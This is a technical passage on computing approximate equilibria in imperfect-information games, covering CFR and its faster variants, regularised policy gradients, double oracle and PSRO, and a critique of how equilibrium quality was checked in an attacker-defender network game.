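| Black | fold | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A raise | meet | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A raise | pass | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 |

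After round 1, only raising and meeting have positive regret, so in round 2 player 1 raises on both colours and player 2 always meets. Bluffing now does badly, so the total regrets on black become 0.125 for raising and 0.375 for folding. In round 3, player 1 raises on black with probability 0.125/0.5 = 1/4, while player 2 still always meets.

The strategies do not settle after that:

| Round | Raise on red | Raise on black | Meet |
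|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |

Player 1 stops bluffing, player 2 eventually responds by passing, and player 1 then starts to bluff again. In round 9, player 1 plays RF and player 2 plays P, so player 1 could gain 1 by raising on black.

The average strategies over the first nine rounds are much better. Player 1 raises on 94 percent of red cards and 19 percent of black ones, and player 2 meets 66 percent of raises. The players' total regrets are 0.775 and 0.575, so their average regrets sum to 1.35/9 = 0.15. Computing the best responses directly gives the same sum. The larger of the two deviation gains, ε, is about 0.118.

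The general bound is very loose here. After nine rounds it guarantees only that the sum is at most 5.7, which is more than the whole range of payoffs. Guaranteeing a sum of at most 0.01 would take about 2.9 million rounds.

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to limit Texas hold'em, which has just under $10^{18}$ states. They grouped similar hands, which left about $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states and 57 million observations. In each round they sampled the cards instead of considering every deal, so an update touched only 18,496 states. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the best response to the resulting strategy within the simplified game won 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure does not cover opponents who distinguish hands that the simplified game merges.

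### Faster versions

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ from 2014 makes three changes to CFR. It resets negative regret totals to zero after every round, gives round $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average strategy, and updates the players in turn instead of simultaneously.

In the card game, passing was player 2's better reply from round 3 on, but its total had fallen to −1.25, so she did not start passing until round 7. If we make only the first change, resetting negative totals to zero, she passes with probability 4/9 in round 4.

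*Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that updating the players in turn often makes the algorithm 10 to 100 times as fast. This speedup remains largely unexplained. Prediction alone doesn't account for it, although a common explanation is that the second player sees the first player's new strategy and so predicts it perfectly. Li and Huang tested this explanation on a family of games with two actions per player. One algorithm used the new strategy as a temporary prediction, while the alternating algorithm added the same information to its running totals. The first algorithm's final sum of deviation gains was 5 to 154 times as large as the alternating algorithm's.

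Discounted CFR (DCFR) shrinks old totals instead of resetting them. With the usual settings, in round $t$ it halves negative totals and multiplies positive ones by $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$. Predictive CFR+ (PCFR+) uses the last round's regrets as a prediction of the next round's. It adds this prediction to the totals before choosing a policy, then removes it.

Rudolph and colleagues ran these algorithms on three of their large board games, with payoffs ranging from −1 to 1. The table gives the mean of the two deviation gains after 512 rounds. Fictitious play, the oldest method in the table, plays a best response to the opponent's average strategy in each round.

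| Algorithm | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
| CFR | 0.0296 | 0.0108 | 0.0162 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| DCFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| PCFR+ | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |

These games have millions of observations, so even plain CFR does far better than its bound. But good benchmark results don't guarantee fast convergence in every game. Zhang and colleagues discuss a zero-sum game with only three actions per player in which the predictive method's error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$. When a player's totals become small, the next regrets change the strategy a lot, which makes that player harder for the opponent to predict. Zhang and colleagues adjust the predictions so that the overall size of the totals never falls, and prove that the error of the average strategies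 then shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. On benchmark games, the new method does about as well as the old one or better.

### Sampling and neural networks

If the game tree is too large to traverse in every round, an algorithm can sample parts of it. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, as the most popular such method. To make its estimates correct on average, the algorithm must divide each sampled regret by the probability of sampling it. A path sampled once in 1,000 rounds therefore gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimates can be very noisy.

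A table of totals may also be too large to store. Deep CFR replaces it with a neural network that estimates regrets from the observation, so it can apply what it learns at one observation to similar ones. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) extends this to the discounted and predictive versions. The network's errors add to the regret, and networks learn poorly from the noisy estimates that sampling produces. ESCHER avoids dividing by small probabilities, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that it must choose actions uniformly to explore, so it may see too few of the positions that matter.

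CFR works unchanged on a Bayesian game with a known common prior, because chance deals the types as it deals cards. *Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2024) considers players who do not know the distribution of types and estimate it from play. Its algorithm averages the regrets over the current beliefs about types, and the regret bound has an extra term that depends on these beliefs.

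### Policy gradients and the last strategy

The average strategy is inconvenient with neural networks because one has to store many past networks or train another network to imitate their average. Using the last strategy would be simpler, but this only works if the learning process stops cycling.

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected utility in sampled games. If both players simply do this, their strategies tend to cycle. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced, adds two terms that hold the policy back:

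$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, q(a) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t) \Big].$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ at the current observation, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term pulls the policy toward a reference policy $\rho$, called the "magnet", which is often uniform. The third term keeps each update small.

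The pull toward $\rho$ also moves the point where learning stops. With a fixed uniform magnet, a policy stops changing once each action's probability is proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$, so even bad actions keep some probability. Two policies that both satisfy this condition form a quantal response equilibrium. In the card game with $\alpha = 0.1$, player 1 then bluffs on about 37 percent of black cards and player 2 meets about 68 percent of raises. These policies form an ε-BNE with ε of about 0.017.

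To get closer to an exact equilibrium, one can reduce $\alpha$ or move the magnet during training. Holeček and Lisý know of no convergence results for MMD with either change. They contrast MMD with R-NaD, which has mastered the board game Stratego. R-NaD builds the pull toward the reference policy into the rewards while keeping the game zero-sum.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods would also work if they were pulled strongly enough toward the uniform policy. They compared three such methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with R-NaD and three algorithms based on older game-solving ideas: NFSP (fictitious play), ESCHER (CFR) and PSRO (collecting best responses). They used three random seeds per setting in the search and ten when rerunning the best settings, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each across the five games.

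None of the other four algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games, but ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. In four of the games, half of PSRO's settings ended with a mean deviation gain above 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. The policy-gradient methods did best on average when the weight on randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it to 0.01 or less by default, which may explain why these methods did badly in earlier studies.

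The comparison covers only five games, four of them similar, and one algorithm from each older family. Longer training might also have changed the ranking. The top-ranked algorithms were still far from equilibrium. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues measured an approximate exploitability of 0.14 for MMD in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where DCFR reached 0.0004. CFR is still much more accurate when a game is small enough to store in a table.

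Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved on these methods by reducing the noise in the estimated value of each action. In matching pennies against a fair coin, showing heads is worth zero on average, but a sampled game always ends in a win or a loss. The usual estimate includes this luck. Fan and Farina's estimate instead averages over later actions, weighted by their known probabilities. In three large games, their method lowered the mean deviation gain by more than 15 percent compared with tuned versions of PPO, MMD and two other methods, using about 5 percent more computation. They cite proofs that regularised policy gradients reach an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, but note that no general convergence theorem covers their method with neural networks.

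*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uniform magnet with a moving average of the network's own past parameters. A uniform magnet keeps pulling the policy toward every action, including useless ones, while a moving average gradually drops actions the policy no longer plays. The new magnet did better in most of the nine test games, especially those with many useless actions. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players choose by walking to a square, it converged within 2 million steps, while one version with a uniform magnet learned nothing for about 7 million. The averaged network was usually less exploitable than the last one.

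Another problem in long games is that random play rarely reaches the important decisions. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions in recorded play. This speeds up learning but can change the equilibrium.

Suppose we train on the card game and start a tenth of the games from "black, raised". Player 2 cannot recognise these games, so she sees more bluffs than player 1 chooses to make. In the equilibrium of the training game, player 1 bluffs on only a ninth of his black cards. In the real game, player 2 could then gain 2/9 by always passing. Lanier and colleagues largely remove this bias by telling both players whether a game started normally, so they can learn a separate strategy for each case.

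### Games that are not zero-sum

In a general-sum game, the players' utilities do not cancel when we add their regrets, but low regret still constrains their joint play. Suppose a mediator draws one of the $T$ rounds at random and tells both players to use their strategies from that round. A player who ignores this plan and follows a fixed policy gains, in expectation, exactly their average regret against that policy. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the plan is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Both players must use strategies from the same round, which *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes as averaging the products of the strategies, not the individual strategies.

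An example in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Two players play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 to each player. Suppose they alternate between a round in which player 1 shows scissors and player 2 shows paper, and a round in which they swap. Each player averages 0. Against the same opponent, always showing rock would also have averaged 0, always showing paper −3.5, and always showing scissors −2.5. Neither player has any regret, so the plan is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium.

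If we average each player's strategies separately, both players show paper or scissors with equal probability, independently of each other. They now tie in half the rounds and earn −3 each on average. Either player could earn 0 by switching to rock, so the average strategies are only a 3-BNE, although both regrets are zero.

Faster learning does not fix this. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) gives a rule that keeps every player's regret below a constant in any finite game, however many rounds they play. The joint play then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of $1/T$. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) proves a similar result with a method that also works for multi-step games. Neither result bounds the deviation gains of the separate average strategies, and a fast method that always does so is unlikely because general-sum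 games are PPAD-hard. One can still run CFR on a general-sum game and use the average strategies as candidates, but finding their ε requires computing both players' best responses.

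## Building up a small set of policies: double oracle and PSRO

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that a small mixture of policies is enough for an approximate equilibrium, but an algorithm still has to find the right policies. The double-oracle algorithm solves a restricted game, in which each player may use only the policies collected so far, then computes each player's best response to the solution and adds it to the game. The restricted game can stay small even when the full table is too large for any computer to store.

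### The double-oracle loop

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed the algorithm for a robot that has to reach a goal while an adversary's hidden sensors try to spot it. Each player starts with any one policy. Every round then has four steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game.
2. For each player, compute a best response to the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium, considering every policy in the full game.
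3. Stop if neither best response gains more than ε.
4. Otherwise, add the best responses to the collections.

In computer science, an oracle is a subroutine that solves one kind of problem, in this case finding a best-response policy. The algorithm is called "double" oracle because each player has one.

The loop must end if the number of policies is finite. The current strategies are an equilibrium among the collected policies, so a player can gain only by switching to a policy outside the collection. Every round that doesn't end the loop therefore adds at least one new policy. In the worst case, the algorithm collects every policy and has to solve the full game.

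In the robot problem, the robot's policies are paths and the adversary's are sensor placements. McMahan and colleagues tested double oracle on seven versions of the problem, and it took 14 to 47 rounds. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds, and solving the whole game as one linear program took 8,713 seconds. The linear program was short of memory in that test, which exaggerates the difference, but on the smallest grid double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the linear program 56.8. The robot cannot detect the sensors as it moves, so its best response is an ordinary shortest path. In a POSG, finding each best response requires solving a POMDP, which is much harder.

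### Four rounds of the card game

Suppose that player 1 starts with FF (always fold) and player 2 with P (always pass).

| Round | Collected policies | Restricted equilibrium | Policy added | Gains of players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FF; P | FF against P | RR | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | FF, RR; P | RR against P | M | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | FF, RR; P, M | RR against M | RF | 0.5 and 0 |
| 4 | FF, RR, RF; P, M | RR 1/3, RF 2/3; M 2/3, P 1/3 | none | 0 and 0 |

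In round 1, player 1 can win the pot every time by raising, because player 2 always passes. After RR is added to his set, she gains by meeting, so M is added to hers. He then gains by no longer bluffing, which requires RF. In round 4, the restricted equilibrium is the exact equilibrium of the full game, which the algorithm reached without adding FR. The larger of the two players' deviation gains was 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 in rounds 1 to 4.

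Each round also gives bounds on the value of the game. In round 3, player 1 can get at most 0.5 against M, and RR guarantees him at least 0, so the value lies between 0 and 0.5. The gap between the bounds is the sum of the two deviation gains. McMahan and colleagues stop when this gap is below ε, which is slightly stricter than requiring each gain to be at most ε.

The result depends partly on how the algorithm breaks ties. In round 1, FR does as well as RR against P. If the algorithm adds FR instead of RR, it needs five rounds and collects all four of player 1's policies. The larger gain then rises from 1 to 1.5 in round 2, because meeting a player who raises only on black is even more profitable. Since the gain can rise from one round to the next, it makes sense to keep the best pair found so far.

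### When it is safe to stop

The stopping test still works if the algorithm cannot find exact best responses, provided we know how good its responses are. Let $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ be the current strategies and $r_i$ the response found for player $i$. Suppose that, for both players, the response gains at most $h$ and is within $d$ of a true best response:

$$U_i(r_i, \sigma_{-i}) - U_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \le h, \qquad \max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) - U_i(r_i, \sigma_{-i}) \le d.$$

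Adding the two inequalities cancels $U_i(r_i, \sigma_{-i})$ and leaves

$$g_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \le h + d.$$

The pair is therefore an $(h+d)$-BNE. The proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the strategies, so it also covers general-sum games and restricted games solved only approximately.

The algorithm can measure $h$, but $d$ is usually unknown. Suppose the search in round 3 of the card game fails to find RF and returns RR, which player 1 already uses. RR gains nothing, so $h = 0$ and the loop stops. But RF would have earned 0.5 more, so $d = 0.5$, and the pair is only a 0.5-BNE.

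The oracle does not have to return a best response. If it finds a policy that gains more than ε whenever one exists, the loop can stop only at an ε-BNE. An oracle that sometimes misses such policies does not guarantee this, even if every policy it finds is an improvement.

### Policy-space response oracles

In many large games, best responses and expected utilities are infeasible to compute exactly. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) replaces both with approximations. Its algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each new policy by reinforcement learning, usually as a neural network. Before each training game, it samples one of the opponent's collected policies from the opponent's current mixed strategy. After training, it adds the new policy to the collection and simulates games against each of the opponent's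 policies to fill in the new cells of the payoff table.

PSRO can use different rules to turn the table into mixed strategies. If the opponent's strategy is always the newest policy, the algorithm is iterated best response. If all collected policies have equal weight, it is a form of fictitious play. If the weights come from a Nash equilibrium, it is double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues see two drawbacks in the Nash rule. In a general-sum game, the new policies may suit only one of several equilibria. Even in a zero-sum game, the new policies are not trained in situations that the equilibrium strategies never reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give each of a player's $K$ policies a probability of at least $\gamma/K$.

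This extra variety can lower a player's payoff. Setting $\gamma = 0.4$, which worked best in their poker tests, would make player 1 use FF at least 13 percent of the time in the last round of the card game. If player 2 meets two thirds of raises, FF earns 1/3 less than RR or RF, so player 1 could gain about 0.044 by dropping it. Using one rule during training and another for the final strategies can avoid this loss, but *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that PSRO typically uses the same rule for both.

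Training against a mixture also makes policies less dependent on a particular opponent. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of policies in laser tag, a game in which players see only what is near and in front of them. Policies that had trained only against their own partner lost 34 to 72 percent of their reward, depending on the map, when paired with policies from separate training runs. Policies trained with a parallel version of PSRO lost 6 to 15 percent.

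In Leduc poker, PSRO approached equilibrium faster at first than NFSP, the neural version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and NFSP ended with a lower sum of deviation gains. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP is more accurate late in a hand because it learns average action probabilities at each observation, whereas PSRO can only mix whole policies. PSRO won more against fixed opponents, but that is a different goal from reaching a small ε.

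### Where the errors come from

If simulation puts every utility within $\eta$ of its true value, a measured gain can be wrong by up to $2\eta$. The guarantee for PSRO therefore becomes

$$g_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \le h + 2\eta + d.$$

Error in solving the restricted game does not need a separate term, because $h$ already includes any resulting loss if the test covers the collected policies as well as the new ones.

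Simulating more games reduces $\eta$. With 1,000 games per cell and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error in any one cell below about 0.043 with 95 percent confidence. The actual ε is often smaller than the bound. If the card game's table wrongly listed RF against M as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the algorithm would have player 1 play RR with probability 0.375 and player 2 play M with probability 0.625. These strategies have an ε of about 0.039, while the bound for an error of 0.1 is 0.2.

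The training error $d$ is harder to control. Longer training may reduce it, but the gain measured with a learned response is only a lower bound on the deviation gain.

### How many policies the loop may need

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that double oracle reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in games with too many states to list. But they also construct small POSGs in which it takes exponentially many rounds.

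In one of them, both players choose a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose $n-1$. If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, which earns 2, while any larger number earns only 1. The restricted equilibrium is then 1 against 1, the best response to 1 is 2, and so on. The algorithm adds every number in turn, and in every round except the last, each player could gain 2 by deviating from the restricted equilibrium.

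This game has a short description as a POSG. The players write their numbers in binary, one digit per step, without seeing each other's digits, and the state only needs to record how the two numbers compare so far. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 possible numbers, and double oracle needs about as many rounds. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much, since on average about a third of the numbers, or 350,000, lie above the larger of the two starting numbers.

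The equilibrium here uses only one policy per player, so double oracle can be slow to find an equilibrium even when one with few policies exists. A game may also need a huge number of policies for an exact equilibrium but few for an approximate one. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, each player picks a string of binary digits, and player 1 wins 1 if the strings differ and loses 1 if they match. An exact equilibrium has to use every string. But once both players have collected the same $t$ strings, which takes about $2t$ rounds, mixing them equally gives an ε of $2/t$. About 400 rounds are therefore enough for an ε of 0.01, however long the strings are.

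Zhang and Sandholm also give a general-sum example in which the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds if it starts from unfavourable policies and always picks the least helpful equilibrium of the restricted game. Solving the restricted game can also be slow in general-sum games.

Combining parts of different policies can reduce the number of rounds. *XDO* (2021) does this by letting a player take, at each observation in the restricted game, any action that some collected policy takes there. In the card game, once FF and RR are collected, player 1 can raise or fold on either colour, so he can play RF without a separate search for it. XDO reaches the exact equilibrium in round 3 instead of round 4. In general, it needs at most as many rounds as there are observations, including those at the end of the game, while the best known bound for PSRO is exponential in that number.

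Later rounds can require much more computation, however, because XDO halves its error tolerance for the restricted game each time it meets the current one. According to *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023), computation may grow fourfold with each halving, so ten halvings could multiply it by about a million. In the worst case, the total computation is still exponential in the number of observations.

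### Choosing policies that improve the whole collection

A best response to the restricted equilibrium may do little to improve the collection as a whole. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that every rule for choosing opponents using only the restricted payoff table has this problem. For any such rule and any number of policies $N$, there is a zero-sum game in which the algorithm either never reaches an equilibrium or has to collect all $N$ policies. In some of these games, different opponents would lead to an equilibrium in a few rounds, but choosing them requires payoffs from outside the restricted game.

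They measure a collection by its population exploitability, the smallest mean deviation gain that any mixture of its policies can achieve when players may deviate to any policy in the full game. In round 3 of the card game, RR against M has a mean gain of 0.25. If player 2 mixed M and P in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, the mean would fall to 1/6. She could already form her equilibrium strategy from the policies in her collection, but she had no reason to do so in the restricted game.

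Global PSRO trains responses to several mixtures of the collected policies, with most of the mixtures chosen at random. It estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the best response that it trained while making that estimate. To save computation, it represents all the candidate responses with a single neural network that takes the mixture as an input.

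Averaged over four runs of 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046 after about 154 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with the Nash rule and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. In the much smaller Kuhn poker, the Nash rule was about as good or slightly better, since the restricted game soon resembles the full one.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the Goofspiel numbers with learned responses, which can miss profitable deviations. Population exploitability also assumes the best possible mixture, which the algorithm's own final strategies may not match. For both reasons, the numbers are not values of ε. The method applies only to zero-sum games, and extending it to general-sum games is an open problem.

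### Using fewer simulated games

Other recent variants try to reduce the computation in each round. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, point out that filling in the payoff table can take more time than training. In a game with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 simulations per cell, filling in the cells added in the latest round takes about 3.4 million simulations, whereas training one response takes about 10,000.

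The imbalance is much smaller with two players. When each has ten policies, the latest round adds 19 cells, which take 19,000 simulations to fill, about as many as training two responses takes. At 100 policies each, it adds 199 cells, which take 199,000 simulations. Filling the table therefore takes most of the simulations only in long runs, but Liu and colleagues note that runs of more than 100 rounds are common in Leduc poker.

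The proposed algorithm addresses this problem by doing without the table. While a new policy trains, the algorithm adjusts the opponent's mixture according to the results of the practice games. It also limits the collection to a fixed size and uses rough records of past results to decide which policy to drop. The reported exploitability is lower than that of earlier methods that avoid the table. But the usual proof that double oracle terminates relies on the collection only growing. If the algorithm can drop a policy and later learn it again, it could in principle repeat this cycle forever.

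*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) halves the number of practice games that PSRO uses in a two-player game. Ordinary PSRO plays separate practice games to train each player's response. The new method records one set of games between the current strategies and trains both responses on it. In Leduc poker, it uses 1 million games instead of 2 million over 100 rounds.

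The games are recorded while both players follow their current strategies, so they may contain little evidence about better alternatives. In Leduc, the basic method stopped improving well before PSRO did. Bighashdel and colleagues largely fixed this by having the players try out the responses still in training during the recorded games. With this change, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy with half the practice games.

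They also prove that if the players explore with probability $\delta$, and each response is within $\epsilon$ of the best against the exploring opponent, the final strategies form an $(\epsilon + 2R\delta)$-equilibrium, where $R$ is the range of payoffs. But the method worked best with $\delta = 0.5$, for which $2R\delta$ equals the whole range, so the guarantee is trivial for the most successful version. The proof sketch also treats exploration as happening once per game, whereas the method explores separately at each decision. With $\delta = 0.1$ and ten decisions, 65 percent of games would include some exploration.

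In another variant, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each response as a computer program, so people can read the policies. The stopping guarantee also applies to these programs, but it still depends on knowing how far each one is from a best response.

### DOAR: a general-sum game with a private type

Lanier and Vorobeychik use a version of PSRO to look for an ε-BNE in *CyGym*. In the version of the game with a private type, the attacker has one exploit known to both players and one private zero-day exploit $z$. Each cell of the payoff table must hold both players' payoffs, averaged over the distribution of $z$. To train a response for the defender, one draws a new $z$ and one of the attacker's policies before every practice game.

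The game starts with 10 devices and lasts 30 steps. At each step, a player picks a type of action, such as attacking or cleaning, and a set of devices to apply it to. Ten devices have 1,024 possible subsets, so each decision has too many options for standard reinforcement learning to handle well. According to Lanier and Vorobeychik, the usual method of rounding a network's continuous output to a discrete action rarely finds good combinations.

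Their algorithm, DOAR (double oracle with actor response ascent), uses a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-run value of an action. It chooses an action like this:

1. For each device, list the actions that affect only that device, along with doing nothing.
2. Score them with the critic and keep the best five.
3. Pick one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores.
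4. Merge the choices for all devices into one joint action.

The number of actions to score grows in proportion to the number of devices instead of doubling with each new device. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that the search can miss combinations, since attacking two devices together may be worth much more than their separate scores indicate. They consider this acceptable because double oracle needs only a better response, not the best one.

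That is enough to make progress, but not to show that the final pair is close to equilibrium. The stopping guarantee would require a bound on $d$, or at least an oracle that always finds a profitable deviation when one exists, and DOAR provides neither. DOAR may not even improve each decision. A joint action can have only one type, and the published pseudocode uses the highest-numbered type among the separate choices. If the search picks cleaning for one device and scanning for another, the pseudocode applies whichever type has the higher number to both. It does not check whether this merged action scores higher than doing nothing.

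### What the payoffs show about ε

Lanier and Vorobeychik tested the final strategies by replacing one player's strategy at a time with a simple baseline. The fixed schedule in the table consists of a scan every 7 days and a full reset every 30. The results for the game with a private exploit were:

| Player who switches | New strategy | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Random actions | 612 | 468 |
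| Attacker | No attack | 612 | 240 |
| Defender | Random actions | −32.4 | −73.2 |
| Defender | No defence | −32.4 | −108.4 |
| Defender | Fixed schedule | −32.4 | −1,500.1 |

The attacker earns 240 without attacking because some devices are compromised at the start. In the version without a private exploit, the attacker's payoff falls from 1,328 to 1,085 if it acts randomly and to 971 if it does not attack. The defender also does worse with no defence or the fixed schedule. The two versions weight the defender's work differently, so comparing their payoffs does not isolate the effect of the private exploit.

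In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching to another policy in the permitted set. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe these results as "simply a confirmation" that the strategies form such an equilibrium, but the test covers only two alternatives for the attacker and three for the defender. All five do worse than the strategies they replace, so the test gives only a lower bound of zero on each player's deviation gain, which holds for any pair of strategies, and no upper bound.

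A poor pair of policies in the card game would pass the same test. Suppose player 1 always raises and player 2 always meets. Player 1 gets 0, and he would still get 0 if he always folded or acted at random. Player 2 would do worse by always passing or by acting at random. Neither player gains by switching to a baseline, but player 1 could gain 0.5 by folding just his black cards, so the pair is only a 0.5-BNE.

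The baselines in *CyGym* are also weak. The defender loses about 14 times as much with the fixed schedule as by doing nothing, so beating that schedule is little evidence of good play. A stronger test would train new responses against the final strategies. Bighashdel and colleagues did this in games too large to compute exact best responses. They trained three new responses for each player, with twice the usual number of practice games, and kept the best. This gives only a lower bound on the gain from deviating, but it includes deviations trained to exploit the strategies being tested.

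Lanier and Vorobeychik report no value of ε. They plot the average equilibrium payoff over the rounds, but a stable payoff would not show that ε is small. In the number-choosing game of Zhang and Sandholm, the restricted equilibrium has payoff 0 in every round, yet until the last round each player could gain 2 by deviating. The two players' payoffs in *CyGym* also differ so much in size that an ε of 30 would be about 5 percent of the attacker's payoff but almost as large as the defender's entire loss.

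This uncertainty also affects what we can learn about the game from the strategies. Lanier and Vorobeychik ran DOAR with different settings. The defender scanned less when work was more valuable, when defence cost more and when the network was larger. With a fixed number of vulnerabilities, a longer list of possible zero-day exploits hurt the attacker, because any one exploit was less likely to work on a given device, but the attacker did better when the number of vulnerabilities grew with the list.

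They also compared games in which the defender knew the zero-day exploit with games in which she did not. In the runs with a fixed number of vulnerabilities, knowing it always helped her, most of all when the list was short. This result was not certain in advance, because extra information can hurt a player in a general-sum game. The explanations for these trends are plausible, but without a value of ε for each setting, we cannot tell how much of a difference comes from the game and how much from how well the search worked.
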